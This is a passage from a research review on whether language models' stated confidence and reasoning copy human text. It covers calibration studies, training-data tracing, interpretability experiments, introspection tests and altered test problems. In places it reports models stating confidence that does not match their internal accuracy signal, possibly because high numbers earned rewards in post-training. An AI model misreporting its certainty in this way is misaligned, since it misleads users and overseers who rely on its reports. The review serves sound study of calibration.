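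Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In strict hierarchies, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, while in the neutral setting several expressed none. People also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. The models' calibration changed greatly between roles, though some of that change may come from following the instruction to impress someone.

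The researchers also counted words and numbers in collections of text. The number 100 was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who were completely certain. Phrases of certainty that were common in the text also tended to be common in the models' replies, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. For percentages, the correlations were weaker, at 0.06 to 0.47. These correlations are what we would expect if the models imitated human text, though the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on those collections.

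### Uncertainty on the same questions

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models with people on the same questions. Kyle Moore, who led this work, is not the Don Moore mentioned above. The models were 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, each with between 1 billion and 13 billion weights.

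The researchers measured human uncertainty mainly by how much people disagreed. If pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, and there are n options, then

Human uncertainty = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

This measure is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 if people divide evenly among the options. If 70% choose one of four options and 10% choose each of the others, it is 0.68. A group can disagree even when each member feels certain, so measuring disagreement is not the same as asking people how sure they are. For a set of general-knowledge questions answered by older adults, the researchers also used average response time, since people tend to take longer when they are unsure.

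They measured the models' uncertainty from token probabilities, so their results don't cover the confidence percentages that models write in their answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that the proper way to test whether a model can judge its own certainty is to ask it how sure it is.

The correlations with human uncertainty were generally weak to moderate. They were clearest on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, where Gemma 2 9B's highest correlation was 0.32. Signals inside the model matched people more closely. On reading questions, only some models showed a correlation. When models answered the general-knowledge questions in their own words, there was almost no correlation with people's response times.

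These correlations could arise without imitation if people and the model find the same questions difficult. Moore and colleagues report no control for this, such as the regression that separates human confidence from the model's accuracy.

Their opinion questions help a little because they have no right answer, so people's and models' uncertainty can't match just because both find the right answer hard to work out. One asks for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach. For nearly all the models, uncertainty on these questions correlated with people's, but very weakly. This counts against the idea that small models closely reproduce human uncertainty.

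Instruction tuning reduced both uncertainty alignment and calibration on the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Tuning may have weakened something the base models had learned from human text. Or it may have made their token probabilities follow their accuracy less closely, which would also weaken any correlation with human uncertainty that arose because the same questions were hard for both people and models. On free-form answers, tuning improved calibration by some measures.

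Moore and colleagues conclude that the models tended to be better calibrated than people. On the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, people's calibration error was 0.21 to 0.23, while every model scored about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. However, the method favours the models because the researchers tried many measures of model uncertainty and grouped the models' answers into bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. They calculated the human error separately for each question, which prevented errors from cancelling.

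### People and chatbots judging their own performance

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots more directly, in five studies that gave both the same tasks and asked them how well they had done. The first two studies involved predictions about American football games and the Oscars. People correctly predicted 60.6% of the football games and estimated that they had got 58.7% right. ChatGPT was right on 66.4% and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard was right on 56.7% and estimated 65.7%.

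In the other three studies, the participants predicted their scores after a short practice round and estimated them again at the end. They identified 20 rough sketches in one study, answered 22 trivia questions in another, and answered 30 questions about an unnamed university in the third. The researchers chose facts about the university that were not available online, so the chatbots could not have memorised them. The table gives average scores.

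| Task | Participant | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
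| University | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| University | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| University | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| University | Claude Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| University | Claude Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks. The chatbots raised theirs in eight of the ten cases, though ChatGPT's increase on the trivia was negligible. Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but its estimate rose from 10 to more than 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that chatbots lack this experience.

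People did not always judge themselves more accurately afterwards. On the trivia questions, they became underconfident, and the average size of their errors did not shrink. Both Claude models became more accurate about their own scores on the same task. The direction of the change is therefore better evidence that the models differ from people than its effect on accuracy is.

Across individual questions, people's confidence correlated more strongly with the chatbots' on the task where both found the same items hard. On the sketches, people and ChatGPT found the same words hard, with a correlation of 0.87 for accuracy on each word and 0.88 for confidence. On the trivia, people and the chatbots did not reliably find the same questions hard. The correlation in confidence was also small for ChatGPT (0.17) and Haiku (0.19), but larger for Gemini (0.37) and Sonnet (0.46). Sonnet's result might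 be a sign of imitation, but it comes from only 22 questions and was the only one of the four that was statistically significant.

The trivia results also include evidence against close copying. People's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while ChatGPT scored 0.57, Gemini 0.62 and Sonnet 0.65. These chatbots' confidence therefore contained some information about their own accuracy that could not have come from copying people's confidence on those questions.

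The human and chatbot samples are less alike than they look in the table. The researchers tested more than 100 different people on each set of trivia questions, but they asked each chatbot the same questions 100 times. Repeated answers from one chatbot are weak evidence of how other models would behave. The chatbots were also the free versions available between late 2023 and March 2025.

### Whether models ought to sound like people

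Some researchers argue that models should express uncertainty as people do, which is a different question from whether they already do. Ulmer and colleagues argue for a limited form of this. People talk to chatbots much as they talk to each other, so they are likely to interpret a chatbot's confident tone as they would a person's. They normally protect themselves from being misled by judging whether a speaker is reliable and whether a claim is plausible, but both are hard to judge when they ask a chatbot about something they don't know.

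*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) studies the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. As Cash and colleagues describe that work, people trusted the answers more than the models' token probabilities warranted.

Ulmer and colleagues want models to use similar phrases for similar levels of confidence, as individual people usually do, and to consider what the user knows. But human language is too imprecise to copy without care. In the studies they review, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also overstate their certainty to persuade someone, or understate it to be polite.

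A model could express confidence in human terms without copying people's judgements. Suppose developers trained it to write "I'm fairly sure" only when its answers are right about 80% of the time. The model would be using a human phrase, but its own accuracy would determine when it used it. A tester should therefore score how human the wording is separately from how well the stated confidence matches the results.

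Moore and colleagues see possible benefits in both similarity and difference. If a model is unsure in the same situations as a person, users can rely on their experience of other people. If it is unsure in different situations, the person and the model can compensate for each other's weaknesses. On Cash's trivia questions, people's confidence did not predict which of their answers were right, so copying it would have made the chatbots' confidence less useful.

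## Tracing where a stated confidence comes from

A model that states 90% confidence in the same answers as people may have learned the number from people's statements of certainty. It may also have estimated its own chance of being right, or learned in post-training that high numbers earn rewards. Comparing more of its replies with people's cannot separate these sources. Even changing the persona in a prompt shows only that a prompt can produce a human pattern of confidence.

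Researchers have therefore looked beyond a model's replies to its training text and the computations that produce its stated confidence. They have also tested whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

### Searching the training data

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, built a method called TracVC to find which training documents push a model towards the confidence it states. The method needs published training data, so they worked mainly with earlier members of the OLMo family. They asked 4,817 questions from five datasets. They first had each model give only an answer, then prompted it again for the probability that the answer was correct.

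For each reply, TracVC searches the training data twice and keeps the ten closest matches each time. The first search uses the words of the question and answer, and the second uses the words of the confidence request and the number the model wrote. For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", the first search looks for text about Foxy Brown, while the second may return any page about confidence. The researchers searched the pre-training and post-training data separately.

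TracVC then estimates how much each document influenced the reply. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers that describes how a training step on that text would change the model. If a step on a document and a step on the reply would change the model in the same direction, training on the document probably made the reply more likely. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

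Influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

Here g₁ is the gradient for the training document and g₂ is the gradient for the model's whole exchange, including the confidence it stated. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. Finally, TracVC compares every document about the content with every document about confidence:

Ratio = pairs in which the content document has more influence / pairs in which the confidence document has more

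A ratio below 1 means that generic text about confidence influences the model's stated confidence more often than text about the question does. With both kinds of training data combined, the ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. The confidence documents had more influence in about 56% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, and the content documents had more influence in about 59% for OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may mimic the language of certainty, perhaps because larger models pick up more superficial patterns, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

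The method has several weaknesses. Both searches match words, so they miss relevant documents that use different vocabulary and pick up irrelevant ones that contain the word "confidence". The influence scores are noisy, and Xia and colleagues warn that such scores are sometimes poor predictors of how the model would change if developers retrained it without a document. They did not check TracVC against another way of estimating influence.

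Different ways of summarizing the same data also lead to different conclusions. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential document was usually one about confidence, which is consistent with the ratio. But the content documents had more influence on average than the confidence documents, which suggests the opposite.

When the researchers removed the stated number from the exchange and recalculated everything, the ratios hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75 and from 1.42 to 1.41. This is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose, because it suggests that the ratio may mostly describe what influenced the surrounding question, answer and request. The researchers took the result as a sign of robustness.

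Even a perfect version of TracVC would not fully test the imitation account. Its ratio separates generic text from relevant text, but the imitation account is about whether a model's stated confidence follows human judgements in either kind of text. A generic page about confidence might not record how sure anyone was, and a relevant page about Foxy Brown may include a fan's firm opinion.

### When the model forms its confidence

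In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues examined a model's internal computations to compare two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model forms its confidence while producing the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked.

A language model processes text in order, and each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. In these experiments, the request for a confidence rating came after the answer, so nothing the model computed at the line break directly after the answer could depend on the request. If the confidence was already represented at that line break, the model had formed it before the request.

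Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In the first, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position. They took the difference between the activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it to the activations at one position, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token directly after the line break had no effect.

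The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, to test whether the line break held only a record of the answer, from which later layers worked out a rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the context had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence cases had no comparable effect.

They then cut connections. Attention is the mechanism by which one position in the text reads another, and a researcher can block it for a chosen pair. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, they found the following:

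| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as for a control connection |
| Final colon reading the line break | Up to about 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |
| Line break reading the answer | About 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |

This is consistent with information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. It counts against the just-in-time hypothesis, which predicts that the first cut would do the most damage. The evidence for the second step is weaker, because cutting it had no effect with the longer prompt used in the main experiments. The researchers suggest that the information passed through the hundred or more tokens in between instead. They regard cached retrieval as the main route but not necessarily the only one.

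The line break played a similar role in experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

The stored signal contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interfering at the position from which the model produces its answer did not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

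These results rule out a crude version of the imitation account, in which the model just writes whatever number tends to follow a request for confidence. They are consistent with a subtler version, in which the stored evaluation estimates how sure a person would be of that answer, which the model learned to do from many examples of people being sure or unsure. The experiments included no human ratings, so they cannot distinguish such an estimate from an estimate of the model's own chance of being right.

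### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence a model states with its internal information about its accuracy. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. A linear formula could estimate this accuracy from the model's activations (correlation 0.80), even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second formula estimated the confidence the model stated when asked only how sure it was.

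Each formula's weights on the activations define a direction. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost unrelated. The base model seems to contain useful information about its accuracy that has little effect on the confidence it states.

Two signals can be related even if their directions are not, because two formulas can use different activations and still give similar estimates. The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between the average of the high cases and the average of the low cases, the cosine reached +0.26. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for high confidence pointed away from the direction for high accuracy.

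The direction for stated confidence did affect what the model wrote. For example, a Mistral model's average confidence on maths questions was 64.7%, and steering moved it as low as 23.1% and as high as 99.0%. Directions found in base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training therefore cannot have created this part of the mechanism from nothing, which makes an origin in human text more plausible. Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy signal to decide how far to steer each reply, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

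### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

Human writing doesn't show how a particular model would continue a particular list of countries. If a model can predict its own continuation better than a well-informed outsider can, it must be using something other than copied text.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a different model can. They showed a model a prompt, such as a list that begins "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asked about the reply it would give, for example what the reply's second character would be. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They first trained it on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

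Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability cannot explain both results, since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples, still below Llama's 48.5%.

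The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions of its own replies matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs the prompt internally and then reads off the property, which an outsider can't do. But GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points, and models failed on longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Before the special training, they did little better than always guessing the most common reply. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report on itself, but ordinary stated confidence may not use this ability.

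### Attempts to repeat the result

Later results are mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models needed significantly less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

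*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another explanation for self-prediction from Song and colleagues. They suggest that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Testing whether Llama predicts its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does cannot rule this out. A fairer test would replace GPT-4o with a near-copy of Llama.

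For confidence, the most relevant test is whether a model can predict when its answers will be right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly, without showing them its answers. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%. When the researchers showed them the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. A single small model trained on the records of eight models also did better than separate predictors trained on one model each. Much of what predicts whether a model will be right evidently applies to all of them.

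Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this common difficulty can hide self-knowledge. Their three models were either all right or all wrong on most questions, and any two agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Signs that one model will succeed can therefore also predict another's success. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's activations to predict success, then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Classifiers that used the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% over those that used the other model's on factual questions, but none on maths questions.

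This pattern makes sense if each model has learned a somewhat different set of facts, while the difficulty of a maths question depends more on the question itself. The 5% would be smaller on an ordinary quiz, because the selection removes every question on which the outsider's success is a good guide to the model's.

A model can also get better at predicting its own responses without knowing anything an outsider couldn't learn. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would change their own responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function did in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers gave two of the function's parameters neutral names. Training improved these predictions, even on prompts from new sources. The researchers call this self-explanation, but they do not infer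 that the models look at their own internal states. That would require showing that another model trained on the same examples predicts the first model's responses less accurately.

A tester should also check whether the answer can be predicted from the question alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels to break their link with the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the most common label.

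### Stated and internal confidence in 30 models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared the stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. At that level, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

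This is partly because many models write nearly the same number every time. A model that always writes 9 cannot show any correlation. Instruction-tuned models had the same problem with token probabilities, which were often close to 1. Their average correlation was 0.172, against 0.118 for base models, a difference that chance could explain. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an error of 0.287, against 0.191 for base models. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the stated number without bringing it closer to the token probability.

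On one task, which involved humorous misspellings of names, accuracy was low but stated confidence correlated strongly with token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both measures followed how familiar the names looked. The two measures can therefore agree without either reflecting accuracy. Stated confidence can also be informative when it disagrees with token probabilities, since in Gemma it drew on a signal mostly absent from them.

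A small study found that stated confidence can be very informative. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement between repeated answers did much worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, because the models sometimes repeated the same mistake every time. Earlier, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also found that models trained on human ratings could state confidence that was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling their answers.

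DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the AUROC figures are fragile. If DeepSeek had been more confident in one of its wrong answers than in any right one, that error alone would have lowered its AUROC by 0.11. The researchers rechecked only the answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and accepted several as right. This was reasonable, but it could remove confident errors but not add any. Rewording the confidence question changed the scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

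The two studies are compatible because one compares stated confidence with token probability, while the other compares it with whether the answers are correct. They also use different models. A high AUROC on trivia isn't enough to identify where the confidence comes from, because people and models may find the same questions obscure.

### Retraining on altered confidence statements

An experiment could settle much of this by changing how certain people appear to be in the training text. Researchers would edit only the expressions of confidence and leave the facts the same. They would raise confidence in chemistry, for example by changing "I think" to "I'm certain" and 70% to 85%, and lower it in history. They would then train one model on the edited text and an otherwise identical model on the original, and ask both about new facts in the two subjects.

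The twin shows what the model would have said without the edits, so the effect of the text is

Pull = (model's change in chemistry − model's change in history) / (text's change in chemistry − text's change in history)

Suppose the edits raise the average confidence in chemistry texts by 15 points and lower it in history texts by 15. If the edited model's stated confidence is 6 points higher than its twin's in chemistry and 6 points lower in history, the pull is 12/30, or 0.4. The pull should be near 1 if the imitation account is right and near 0 if the prediction account is right. The two subjects are edited in opposite directions so that a general change of tone, which would affect both alike, cancels out.

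A model might become surer about chemistry by treating experts' confidence as evidence, as a sensible reader would, rather than by copying it. To prevent this, the text should include enough outcomes to show how often the edited statements are right. The two models should also answer equally accurately and give their answers similar token probabilities. If they don't, the edits have changed more than stated confidence. The edited sentences should not resemble the test prompts, because almost any model will repeat a number it was trained to give in the same format.

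Ideally, the edits would be made to the pre-training data, which contains most of the human writing a model learns from. Training two models the size of DatedGPT, the small date-limited models described earlier, would cost about $8,000 at the rate used there, but they might be too weak to state sensible confidence. Training an existing model further on the edited text would be easier, but the original statements would already have influenced it.

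No published study appears to have done this. Several have retrained the stated number in other ways. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains it with a version of the Brier score, and *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) attaches corrected confidence levels to a model's own answers and trains on the result. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* comes closer to holding everything else fixed. Its method keeps each response's reasoning and answer, and replaces only the confidence with

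Target = 0.5 × share of 50 attempts that were right + 0.5 × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If the model answers a question correctly in 30 of 50 attempts, the method assigns 80% confidence to each right answer and 30% to each wrong one. Across the 50 attempts, these average 60%, the model's actual success rate. The method trains the model's stated confidence on all responses but its reasoning only on correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes. The method improved calibration with five kinds of reward training and left accuracy about the same.

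*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) is the most closely related study because it includes the right kind of control. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions, with confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. A second copy was trained on the same answers, but with the targets shuffled between questions. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.554 before training, 0.774 with the real targets and 0.501 with the shuffled ones. Practice at writing percentages therefore improved AUROC only when the percentages matched the questions.

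That version was exploratory. The version Cacioli had registered in advance failed because it kept only questions the model usually got right, which left almost no examples of low confidence. Even in the successful version, the model almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed its answers as well as its confidence.

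In all four studies, the training targets came from the model's own record. Researchers could also train a third copy of Cacioli's model on the confidence of people who had answered the same questions. This experiment would be cheap, but it would show only that a model can learn human confidence when taught it directly, whereas under the imitation account, models pick it up from ordinary text.

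## Ruling out memorised problems and surface patterns

Most of the evidence so far has been about confidence. Tests of reasoning have a further difficulty, because many of them use famous problems from psychology. The psychologist Shane Frederick included this one in a short test in 2005:

*A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?*

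The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

Textbooks, blogs and news articles have printed the bat-and-ball problem many times, usually with the right answer, the usual wrong answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong. A model trained on that text can answer "5 cents" without working anything out. It can also answer "10 cents" without making the reasoning error that people make, because the text so often gives that as the typical reply. Forecasting tests have a similar flaw when the training text includes the outcomes, but here it includes the human error as well as the right answer, so we learn little from either reply.

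### Altering the bat-and-ball problem

If the two items cost T together and differ in price by D, the cheaper one costs (T − D) / 2, and the usual error is T − D. A tester can therefore keep the structure and change everything else:

*A kettle and its lid cost $2.60 together. The kettle costs $2.20 more than the lid. How much does the lid cost?*

The right answer is 20 cents, and a person who made the usual error would say 40 cents. Remembering "5 cents" is no help. But a model may have seen so many variants that it has learned a recipe, "subtract, then halve", which it applies to anything that looks like this problem. To catch that, the tester can keep the wording and change the structure:

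*A bat and a ball cost $1.30 in total. The bat costs $1.00. How much does the ball cost?*

The bat-and-ball problem can be changed so that the bat and ball cost $1.30 together and the bat costs $1.00. The ball then costs 30 cents, by simple subtraction. A model that recalls the answer to the original problem will give 5 cents, and one that applies the original solution method will give 15 cents. The total has to change from $1.10 because otherwise the right answer would be 10 cents, which a model could also give by recalling the famous human error.

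A full test has five steps:

1. Write new problems with the same structure as the old ones, and keep them off the internet until the test is over.
2. Make many copies of each problem with different names and numbers, choosing numbers that don't make the arithmetic harder.
3. Change the structure but keep the look.
4. Remove information that the task needs. "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total. How much does the ball cost?" has no single answer.
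5. Give people the same versions. Each person should see only one version of a problem, and the tester should ask whether they already knew it.

| Step | Imitation account | Prediction account | Memorisation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | The usual human error, about as often as people make it | The right answer | The right answer only if the model recognises the type |
| New names and numbers | Accuracy changes only where people's does | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls when the numbers differ from the printed ones |
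| New structure, old look | The answer people give to the new version | The right answer to the new version | The answer or recipe from the old version |
| Missing information | Whatever people say, including any guesses | A reply that there is not enough information | The old answer |
| Comparison with people | The model fails on the same versions as people | The model's failures need not match people's | The model fails most on versions that look familiar but have new answers |

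The third step does little to distinguish imitation from prediction, since nearly everyone can subtract $1.00 from $1.30. The kettle problem distinguishes them better. No single version distinguishes all three accounts, so the tester needs the whole set.

### What altered problems have shown

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) used something like the third step, changing a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, one task became addition in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the ordinary ones. The researchers also checked separately whether the models had understood the new rules, so that they would not mistake a misread instruction for a failure of reasoning.

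A year later, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. New numbers lowered the models' scores more than new names did. Another version added a sentence that had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the irrelevant detail is that five of them are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Such additions lowered scores by as much as 65%.

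Both studies compared models' scores on familiar and altered versions of problems, so they are evidence about memorisation more than imitation. Their results also come from older models that are now far behind the best ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google researchers published on 24 November 2026, is a better guide to current models. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

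The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family as solved only if a model answered every variant correctly on every try, the same five solved 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. Each of the five solved every family at least once. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

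Much of the fall from 97% to 86% may be simple arithmetic rather than a sign that the variants confused the models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. A model that depends on surface features would be consistent when it repeats one question and inconsistent across variants of that question. A tester should therefore report the two kinds of consistency separately.

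The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so errors are more common than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text questions, where the best models now make few errors.

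SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, offers similar evidence. It was designed as a test on which ordinary people beat the best models. The human average was 83.7%, based on only nine people. The site has since crossed out its statement that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%.

### A test with newly written stories

In a false-belief task, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone else moves the book to a basket. John should look for it in the box, because he doesn't know it was moved. In a version where he stays and watches, he should look in the basket. Psychologists have used this task for decades, so a model could have memorised the standard story.

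To avoid this problem, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 12 scenarios that some of them had written for an earlier study. Each has 16 versions, which vary in whether John sees the book being moved, which place the story mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". A model that always picks the place mentioned last, for example, will be right only half the time. The researchers compared the probabilities that 41 open models gave to the two places with the answers of 613 people, each of whom completed one story.

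People were right about 82.7% of the time. The best models reached 74.5%, and the average across models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights in the main test. Accuracy rose with size, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

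Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the final sentence used "John thinks" rather than "John looks". The size of this effect in people was well within the range for the models, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could in principle explain the effect of the wording, but not people's full sensitivity to what John knows. A test of wording alone would have shown a close match between people and models.

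### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover many experiments with one language model, called Centaur.

They first built a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote each person's session as text. In one experiment, for example, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines, and the text includes the instructions, each key the person pressed and the points they won or lost.

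The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, on these sessions. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the tokens that recorded people's choices counted towards the training penalty. Centaur therefore learned to predict what a person would do next, whether or not it was the best choice.

This means Centaur was designed to imitate people, so its success cannot show that ordinary language models do too. But the debate over it is a useful example of how to test that claim.

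Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They then tested it on experiments increasingly different from the training data. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty on people's actual choices, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
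| Same task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, to the choice the person made. Llama typically assigned 56%, and the psychologists' models 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

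Some of the new tests were close to the training data. Psych-101 included the original spaceship version of the magic-carpet task, as well as slot-machine tasks with two machines and with more than three. The logic questions were less like the training data. They came from an admission test that normally offers five options per question. If the experiment did too, a model that gave each option a 20% chance would have a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. Centaur did better than Llama on these questions, but this may be because it was less confident when it was wrong about people's answers.

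### Taking away the task

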